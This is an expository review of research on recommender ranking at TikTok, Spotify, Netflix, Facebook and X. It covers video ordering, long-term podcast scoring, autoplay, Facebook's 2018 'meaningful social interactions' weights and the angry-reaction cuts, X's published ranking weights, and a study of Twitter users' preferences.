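Experiments on TikTok give mixed evidence about whether the order of videos matters. TikTok sends the user's device ordered lists of about 30 videos. *SILC* (2026), which proposes rearranging these lists to reduce network traffic, tested whether people would mind. Forty-four participants used their own TikTok accounts for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension shuffled each list, and participants were not told which session it was. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated both sessions 4.92 for engagement on average.

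This suggests that the choice of videos matters more than their order within a short list. But ratings varied so much that the experiment could have missed a true difference of about 0.4 points. It also didn't test the effect of order over longer periods, or in a feed that can't adjust to what the user has just watched.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which the extension removed videos at random. Removing 30% lowered the average rating from 5.26 to 4.79, while removing 5% made no detectable difference. One explanation in the paper is that TikTok spaces out similar videos and the removals disrupted that spacing. Shuffling should disrupt it too, but it had no visible effect. Removing videos also changes what people see, so this experiment is weaker evidence about order than the shuffling one. Both studies were small.

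In the sessions without removals, people rated content quality slightly higher when the mix of topics differed more from their viewing history. That fits with satiation, but it is only a correlation.

### Personalised podcasts and narrower listening

Recommendations can also affect variety over a longer period than one session. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment that Spotify ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. All saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For the control group, Spotify chose the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the other group, a neural network chose podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. The row looked the same in both groups,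 so the experiment directly compares the two ways of choosing podcasts.

Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90%, from about 8 per 100 users to about 10. The increase came from more people trying a podcast. Those who would have tried one anyway didn't listen to more.

To measure the variety of each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy, which is based on the share of streams in each podcast category:

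entropy = −sum of (share × natural logarithm of share)

Someone who listens to only one category has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits their listening equally between two has 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalised recommendations, so their listening was less varied on average. Personalisation also brought in extra listeners, who could have lowered the average because they may have had narrower tastes. But Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that their entropy fell too. A measure of how much listeners differed from one another rose by 5.96%.

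The recommendations also increased podcast streams that began outside the home screen by 10.47% and made them slightly less varied. These effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, which suggests that two weeks of personalised recommendations did not permanently change people's tastes.

Holtz and colleagues cite earlier Spotify research in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service. If variety itself keeps people subscribed, Spotify could eventually lose customers by using a recommender designed only to increase streams. The experiment didn't measure whether people enjoyed the podcasts, so the narrower listening could mean that the recommendations matched their tastes or that they offered too little else.

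### Ranking for listening weeks later

The number of streams over two weeks is also weak evidence of whether people will keep listening. Continued listening is a delayed reward, an outcome that arrives long after the decision that led to it, as when a listener still follows a podcast two months after Spotify recommended it. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) illustrates the problem with two invented kinds of content. "Chocolate" gets a strong response now but reduces engagement over time, while "kale" does the opposite, so a system that learns only from immediate responses will choose chocolate.

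Learning from later outcomes is hard because each recommendation is a tiny part of someone's experience. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's health over a lifetime. Their solution at Spotify was to predict only how often someone would return to the recommended podcast, instead of everything they would do in the app. For podcasts that a person hasn't tried, the score is:

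score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of return days)

A podcast's score is the chance that a person will listen to it for the first time, multiplied by the number of days they would play it over about two months, including the first. If podcast A has a 10% chance of a first listen and the listener would return on 2 later days, it scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. Podcast B, with a 6% chance and 9 return days, scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60. Spotify's old method would have recommended A because it ranked podcasts only by the chance of a first listen.

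The first live test showed each user one recommended podcast on a home-screen banner and tracked their listening for 60 days. Editors in 12 markets had picked 3 to 74 eligible podcasts per market. For 37% of users, all the methods in the test chose the same podcast. Among the rest, the new score increased time spent on the recommended podcast by 81% and the number of days people played it by 32%. Fewer people tried the recommended podcast, a trade-off the formula implies.

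A second test ran for nine weeks and used the score to order a whole row of podcasts drawn from a catalogue of tens of thousands. In week eight, users with the new ranking spent 1.7% more time on podcasts overall. Over the first six weeks, they spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered podcasts. The 1.7% is a better guide to the effect on people's habits than the 81%, which counts only one podcast per person. A 1.7% gain is large for one row on the home screen, and it took weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it.

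But the method had trouble with new podcasts, because Spotify had to wait 60 days to see how often listeners returned. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, shortened the wait by using each day's listening as it came in. Their model learns from older podcasts how early listening relates to later listening, uses this to make an initial forecast, and then revises the forecast and its uncertainty every day.

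Suppose podcasts of a certain kind usually bring listeners back on one day in the first week and six days over two months. If a new one brings people back on two days in the first week, the model might raise its forecast from six days to nine, rather than doubling it to twelve, because early enthusiasm can fade and the first listeners may be unusually keen. By week three, the model has more evidence and can revise the forecast again.

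In simulations with Spotify data, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their model that learned only from whether people returned the day after discovering a podcast. It kept making poor recommendations, while the full model did almost as well as a hypothetical system given all 60 days of listening data immediately.

Spotify then ran a two-month live test on hundreds of millions of users. Each time a newly released podcast appeared on a user's screen, it led to over 50% more listening over the next 60 days than under the previous method. The number of recommendations for new podcasts barely changed, so the improvement came from recommending different new podcasts or showing them to different people. Across all podcasts in the row, listening time per recommendation rose by more than 10%, though slightly fewer recommendations led to a first listen.

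Maystre and colleagues describe their aim as long-term satisfaction, but they measured only listening. Returning to a podcast for two months is better evidence that someone values it than a single click is. It still doesn't show whether the extra listening made people happier, or what they would otherwise have done with the time.

Netflix also uses early signals in place of long-term outcomes. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. Because such a model might otherwise favour binge-watching over discovering new titles, Netflix gives more weight in training to the kinds of viewing that past data link to good long-term outcomes.

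*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which better recommendations increased the number of titles people completed by 1.3% and the number of positive thumbs ratings they gave by 0.57%. A title counted as complete if someone watched at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day, depending on the measure, so the figure includes films that people gave up on. The thumbs ratings are a closer measure of satisfaction because they are viewers' own judgements. People found more titles they liked partly because they played more titles, and the average title was about as good a match as before.

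### Autoplay and the decision to stop

When an episode ends on Netflix, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. With autoplay off, the next episode plays only if the viewer presses a button. Autoplay therefore makes viewers decide to stop rather than decide to continue. This matters most when they are tired, distracted or undecided, because if they do nothing, another episode plays. Netflix turns autoplay on by default, and users can turn it off only through their account settings in a web browser.

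Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, tested autoplay on 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week. They randomly assigned 38 to turn it off and 38 to leave it on, for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. A browser extension checked the setting, which applied to all of a participant's devices. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the researchers could compare the study period with the previous six months.

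Before the study, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions that lasted 56 minutes on average. Turning autoplay off had these effects relative to the control group:

| Measure | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|
| Daily viewing | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between items in a session | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | No significant change |

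Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The 21 minutes is therefore the difference between the two groups' increases, not a cut from normal viewing. Session length is easier to interpret because it stayed about the same in the control group and fell in the group without autoplay. People in that group did not start sessions more often to make up for the lost time.

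The records show what Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and autoplay can keep running after a viewer has fallen asleep. Some of the reduction in recorded minutes may therefore be episodes that nobody was watching. That would still be an effect of autoplay, but the reduction in actual viewing would be smaller than the recorded one.

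The study is also small and short. Schaffner and colleagues compared the changes with 164 earlier periods to judge whether they were unusual, but most of those periods overlapped, so together they contain only about as much information as 16 separate ones. They excluded some participants who didn't turn autoplay off when asked, so this wasn't a strict intention-to-treat analysis. The evidence that autoplay lengthens sessions is fairly good, but the number of minutes it adds is uncertain.

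Before the study, 95% of participants agreed that they were in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, even though all of them had autoplay on. People can feel in control and still be influenced by a default, since they rarely see how long they would have watched without it.

Afterwards, about half of the group without autoplay planned to turn it back on, usually out of convenience or habit. About a third planned to keep it off, and 13% were undecided. Some said having to press a button made them more aware of how many episodes they had watched. Participants gave these answers without knowing the study's results. Schaffner and colleagues did not measure whether turning autoplay off made people more satisfied with their viewing.

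UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay* quotes a criticism that the five-second countdown is "hardly enough time" for viewers to reconsider why they opened Netflix. Schaffner and colleagues suggest letting users set a longer countdown or choose how many episodes can play before autoplay stops. Either option would keep some of the convenience, but their experiment only compared having autoplay on with having it off.

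### Control, satisfaction and regret

Few studies of sequencing or autoplay measure how people feel afterwards, and the Spotify and Netflix experiments did not measure mood or life satisfaction. Research on people's sense of control comes closer to measuring wellbeing. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021). Respondents mostly said that autoplay and recommendations reduced their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. Like autoplay, a playlist determines what comes next, but the user has chosen it in advance.

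*SwitchTube* (2026) tests this with three versions of a video app. Focus let people search without seeing recommendations on the homepage, Explore always showed recommendations, and Switch let people move between the two. Participants rated Switch the most satisfying and Explore the least. The researchers had predicted that Focus would come last, because they expected recommendations to make people more satisfied in the short term. The app was a prototype, and one participant complained about its limited choice of videos and poor search. Explore might have done better with YouTube's real recommendations. The result is stronger evidence for letting people turn recommendations off than for removing them altogether.

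Regret may reveal problems that an immediate rating misses. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, treats regret as a person's own judgement that a session conflicted with what they otherwise valued. It cites an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots, in which regret was highest when people strayed from what they had opened their phone to do, including when recommendations drew them away. People strayed in about 60% of sessions. The analysis can't show that recommendations caused the regret, because someone who is bored or avoiding work may be more likely both to stray and to regret it.

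An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the recommendations and then asking people about the session. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a research platform that can change the recommendations in this way. In a small trial, researchers varied the recommendations beside each video and kept the homepage feed, the stock of videos and the interface the same. When the recommendations were more diverse, people went back to the homepage feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate. The trial measured session length and what people did next, so it can't show whether they went back because they were dissatisfied with the suggestions or because they had finished with a topic.

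## Facebook: the 2018 change to ranking weights

Much of Facebook's feed consists of posts by its users, whereas Netflix and Spotify rank finished films and recordings. A change to Facebook's ranking can therefore alter what people write as well as what they see. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that started conversations, and said this would be better for people's wellbeing. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents that contained the ranking weights and employees' warnings that the weights rewarded anger.

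### From EdgeRank to predicted responses

Facebook's early formula, EdgeRank, multiplied three numbers for each action on a post and added up the results:

score = sum of (affinity × type of action × recency)

Affinity measured how close the user was to whoever posted. Weight depended on what people had done, such as liking or commenting, and recency shrank as the post aged. Suppose a comment has a weight of 4. With an affinity of 0.8 and a recency of 0.5, a comment on a close friend's photo from yesterday adds 1.6 points. A comment on a new photo from a distant acquaintance, with an affinity of 0.2 and a recency of 1, adds 0.8.

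In 2011 Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning, and by 2013 the new system used about 100,000 factors. It could predict how a particular user would respond to a post, but engineers still had to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like.

### The emotional contagion experiment

Facebook also used the feed to study emotion. For one week in January 2012, it hid some of friends' posts from the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. One hid posts containing a positive word, and the other hid posts containing a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given visit, depending on the user. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds left out a similar share of posts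 at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

The researchers then counted emotional words in what people wrote. When the feed contained fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it contained fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was 0.02 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to just below the 51st. The paper gives the smallest as 0.001 SD, although its test statistic implies about 0.01. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a site with so many users.

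It is less clear that anyone's mood changed. The researchers didn't ask participants how they felt, and their software counted words from a list, so "not happy" would count as positive. Kramer and colleagues argued that copying friends' words can't fully explain the result, because hiding negative posts also led people to use more positive words. But people may match the general tone of a feed without feeling any different, for instance by holding back a cheerful post when everyone else seems gloomy.

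Nobody asked the people in the study for their consent. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, and Cornell University's ethics board decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), later defended the decision to publish. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. But Verma expressed concern that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

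### Why Facebook changed its goal

In *Hard Questions* (December 2017), Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke set out the research behind the company's new approach. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts. In one experiment, researchers randomly chose some students to spend ten minutes reading Facebook and had others use it to post or talk to friends. By that evening, the readers felt worse than the others. In a study with Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in social support, loneliness and depression. The improvements were larger when people talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates wasn't enough on its own.

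This evidence was stronger for conversations between friends than for activity in general. Ginsberg and Burke also cite a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though liking is a form of activity. Valkenburg, a media researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later reviewed the literature with colleagues and found that most studies did not support the expected links between active or passive use and wellbeing. They suggested that time spent on each is too coarse a measure because it ignores what people see, who sends it and who receives it.

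Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2018 that product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions", according to Fortune (2018). Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. Posts from friends and family would also take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Mosseri promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

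Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the January 2018 change. Facebook (2018) told investors that it had already reduced usage by roughly 50 million hours a day in late 2017, partly by showing fewer viral videos. The reduction was about 5% of all time on the site, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). It came before the new weights, so it isn't evidence of their effect.

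Facebook also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the leaked documents, describes a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Original posts by users had been declining for years. Employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, and the company meant the change to reverse these trends. This motive is compatible with a sincere belief that conversation is good for people.

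### Points for each response

Facebook built a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, which gave points to each kind of response. These are the values for early 2018, as Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, and CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* report them:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
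| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Ordinary comment, or RSVP to an event | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment had at least five different words or similar units of text. Hagey and Horwitz give 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP, but the accounts otherwise agree on the main values. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the two people's relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points.

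Facebook set these values in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about how they responded, which supported the multipliers. Metz also describes experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments. Facebook used the results to predict how many more original posts they would write, so the points partly reflected how much a response encouraged people to keep posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, criticised the surveys for apparently not asking about the content of the posts or comments.

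The table compares two invented posts, a friend's wedding photo and a news story attacking a politician, to show how much the points matter. For each post, it gives the responses expected from friends per 100 people who see it, followed by three scores. The first score counts every response as 1 for comparison; Facebook never used this formula. The last uses the weights of late 2020, when "love" was worth 2 points and "angry" 0, and assumes that a significant comment was still worth 30.

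| Post | Likes | Love | Angry | Significant comments | Simple count | Early 2018 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 20 | 4 | 0 | 1 | **25** | 70 | **58** |
| Political attack | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 15 | **76** | 36 |

The photo gets more responses, but under the early 2018 weights it scores 20 + (4 × 5) + 30 = 70, and the attack scores 6 + (8 × 5) + 30 = 76. Under the late 2020 weights, the photo returns to first place. But if the attack drew two significant comments instead of one, it would score 66 and lead again, even with no points for anger and even if both comments came from readers who hated it.

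Facebook had chosen this metric at least partly for people's wellbeing, but it was a count of behaviour. The points depended on whether the other person was a friend or a stranger and whether they left a long comment or a like, but not on whether the comment was congratulations or an insult. The formula also included no measure of how either person felt afterwards. The evidence that talking to close friends can help people supported encouraging a particular kind of conversation, but the formula rewarded many other kinds too.

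### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks supposedly typical of white people. Users shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", as Hagey and Horwitz report. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

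Facebook's own analysis gave the complaint some support. In November 2018 an employee found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, because a shocking story can attract both clicks and angry comments, but the pattern still gives publishers a reason to prefer shocking stories.

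Political parties described similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their negative campaigning. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and the explanation is plausible because parties can see which of their posts spread.

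An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed publishers' response to the new weights. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company ran three tests on a subset of users before launch. But a publisher has little reason to change its posts for a small test group, and, as with holdouts, any change it does make reaches both the test and control groups.

### Anger, reshares and the later cuts

The high value of emoji reactions dates from 2017, before the MSI launch. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook saw a reaction as a sign of stronger emotion than a like. A Facebook employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts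 and low-quality news. CBS News quotes an internal report from that December, which concluded that many things that generate engagement "leave users divided and depressed".

People could also send the wrong signal without knowing it. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show dislike, but pressing it or leaving a critical comment could lead Facebook to show them more of what they disliked.

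The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the original weights. It argued that people choose emoji reactions less often than likes, so a reaction may be a stronger sign of interest. It also pointed out that people used "love" far more often than "angry". Merrill and Oremus give weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points for each emoji reaction, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the points from all three. This is a good reason to doubt that angry reactions dominated the whole feed. But these totals cover all posts, so they are weak evidence about political news, where angry reactions were concentrated.

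The system also raised a post's rank if it predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Employees called this component downstream MSI. In early tests on political and health posts, reducing it also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then, Facebook was using MSI to rank posts, set goals for product teams and decide whether to approve new features.

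Facebook's efforts to demote harmful posts could also fail because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored as much as a billion. Halving the score of an average post would push it well down the feed, but a post with a billion points would stay near the top even after losing half of them.

The weight of the angry reaction fell in stages:

| Date | Change |
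|---|---|
| 2018 | All emoji reactions cut from 5 points to 4 |
| 2020 | All emoji reactions cut to 1.5 |
| September 2020 | "Angry" cut to 0, "love" and "sad" raised to 2 |

Proposals to treat anger differently from other reactions had circulated since July 2019, but Facebook at first held back because it was cautious about distinguishing between emotions. Later research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Public relations also played a part. According to an internal document quoted by Metz, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

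After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. Facebook also changed other weights and stopped counting single-character comments at around the same time, so the cut may not account for the whole improvement. The result still weakens the argument that Facebook had to tolerate such material to keep people active.

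### What happened to usage and satisfaction

Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found that time on Facebook had fallen, the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that MSI increased the time people spent on their News Feeds, along with social interactions, daily users and revenue. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but neither gives figures.

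The results also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

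Users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, but in repeated surveys in summer 2018 many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz report a test of whether the change improved people's mood or life satisfaction, which was Zuckerberg's stated justification for it.

### Facebook's reply

Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, responded for the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" from leaked material and attributing false motives to the company's leaders. He argued that not every proposal from a researcher is worth adopting, and that rejecting one doesn't mean the company ignores its research. He added that researchers had not agreed on how social media affects wellbeing.

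This is partly fair, because some of the documents are one employee's opinion. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation arguing that ranking discourages personal sharing by leaving almost no downside to having friends one doesn't care about. Other employees disagreed in the comments. But selective quotation can't explain the point values, which several news organisations reported from the documents, and a Facebook spokesperson confirmed that "angry" was worth nothing. The evidence is strong on how the formula worked, weaker on how much it changed politics, and very thin on whether it made anyone happier or unhappier.

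The dispute has continued in court. In February 2026, Arvind Narayanan testified in New Mexico that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had misled users by calling a measure of engagement "meaningful social interactions" (Hughes, 2026, *For Meta, ‘meaningful’ interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*).

### Signals and surveys today

In April 2021 Facebook said it would give more weight to surveys asking whether posts were "worth your time" (The Star, *Facebook wants users’ responses to improve feeds*, 2021). Meta now describes more than 100 prediction models for posts from friends, groups and pages, and sorts the main ones into categories by how well they identify valuable posts. The category it uses most often includes the chance that someone will "meaningfully interact" with a post, which Meta defines as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing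 and spending time viewing it. The next category includes the prediction of whether a post will be worth the user's time.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains that a simple model first selects about 500 posts, which the system then scores and orders. It lists some of the system's significant predictions, all of which concern behaviour, such as whether someone will scroll past a post, open it in full screen or follow a link out of Facebook. Meta has also partly reversed its retreat from political posts. Its page *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025, says that after testing various approaches, Meta decided to treat these posts more like other content.

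Surveys affect ranking more directly in Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey in which a random sample of viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A model trained on these ratings predicts viewers' interest, and Facebook modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low.

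When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules identified 45.4% of the videos that viewers said matched their interests. A new model raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%, respectively. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

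Asking people whether a video matches their interests is better than inferring interest from a comment or a pause, but the question covers only one kind of satisfaction. Someone with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that a diet video matches their interests very well. Meta reports that the new ranking also improved retention, but gives no results for mood or for how people felt about the time they spent.

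## X: engagement ranking compared with what users say they want

Facebook's ranking weights became public through leaked documents, but X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so anyone can check which actions raise a post's rank in its For You feed. The code doesn't show whether people want the posts that reach the top, so in February 2023 researchers asked them. Users slightly preferred the posts Twitter's algorithm chose to the newest posts from accounts they followed, but for political posts they preferred the newest.

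### The 2023 weights

Twitter first released its code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, its owner, promised that outsiders could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the site would show people. Each post's ranking score was a weighted sum of users' predicted actions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author interacted with the reply. Hello AI's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* lists the larger reply weight as 75 points and the weight of a user reporting the post as about −369. Combined with the audit's ratios, the 75 points implies 0.5 points for a like and 13.5 for an ordinary reply.

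The formula also gave a large negative weight to the chance that a user would press something like "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* describes this as welcome because it let people improve their feeds by spending some time rejecting posts. The code also multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else.

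Critics quoted in Robison's *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest'* (2023) objected that the release lacked data needed to understand it. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, among the missing parts. Without them, nobody outside the company could calculate the system's estimate of how likely a given person was to reply. Engineers choose the ranking weights, a separate short list of numbers that set how much a predicted reply should count.

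In a September 2025 update, X also withheld the ranking weights, replacing all 30 with a placeholder value of zero. Bekavac and Mayer traced the code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it relied on something X hadn't released. They could see that the system predicted 15 kinds of engagement, but not which ones raised a post's ranking. The update also contained code that used Grok, the language model made by Musk's xAI, to label posts. The labels included "spam", "low quality" and "slop", and the code defined none of them.

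### A ranker built on Grok

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system. Its main model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. PPC Land reports that X adapted the design from Grok-1, an early version of Grok. Phoenix uses a viewer's recent activity to predict what they will do with each candidate post. X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the signals that engineers had designed for the model.

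X's engineers still decide how much each of the model's predictions counts. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, found that the May 2026 version still added up 22 predicted actions using weights tuned by engineers. X at first kept those weights private, and researchers told Engadget that the January release offered little useful transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

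X published the weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights from the release, and the table uses some of them. The chances are invented and describe one viewer and one post.

| Predicted action | Weight | Chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
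| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.067 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will do something, and the formula doesn't count what other people have already done. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude, after the release, that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, explains the mistake. X added a note to the same effect, saying that the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. In the example, reports affect the score least, even though their weight is by far the largest.

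If the post is provocative and the chance of a reply is 3% instead of 1%, the score rises from 0.067 to 0.167, even if the reply would be furious. The chance of "not interested" would have to rise from 0.1% to about 0.33% to cancel the gain. X's formula can therefore demote posts that annoy people, but only if those people press the "not interested" button instead of just arguing or scrolling on.

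X adjusts the scores after adding them up. JOPR reports that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. If two people follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, which resembles Facebook's 2018 attempt to favour conversations between people who know each other.

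The weights have kept changing. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, describes the early December 2026 version in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. A like is now worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. Relative to a like, the penalty has shrunk since August, from about 86 times as much to 79. Mick presents it as harsher, which is true relative to copying a link, still worth 20. The new version also describes a label for posts that fish for replies. Posts with this label would earn no points for predicted replies. One of the switches for this isn't in the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that X is using it.

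X still withholds several important parts. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the trained version of Phoenix that X runs, the prompts for the system that labels posts, the advertising auction and some safety thresholds. Readers also cannot tell from published code whether a company is running it. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk said in July 2026 that X would release its entire codebase after a security review and invite outsiders to check that it matches the live system.

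### Asking users about each post

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of whether people want what this kind of ranking selects. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 active Twitter users in the United States, without Twitter's help, who took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten posts in the person's ranked timeline and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets in random order and asked about every post.

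Participants rated how happy, angry, sad or anxious the author of each post seemed, and how much the post made them feel each of these emotions. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was about a political or social issue, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right and judged whether the author was hostile to the author's political opponents. They also said whether the post made them feel better or worse about their own side and about their opponents.

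The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the answers about chronological posts.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| Hostility to the other side (political posts) | +0.24 |
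| Reader's feelings about their own side (political posts) | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side (political posts) | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

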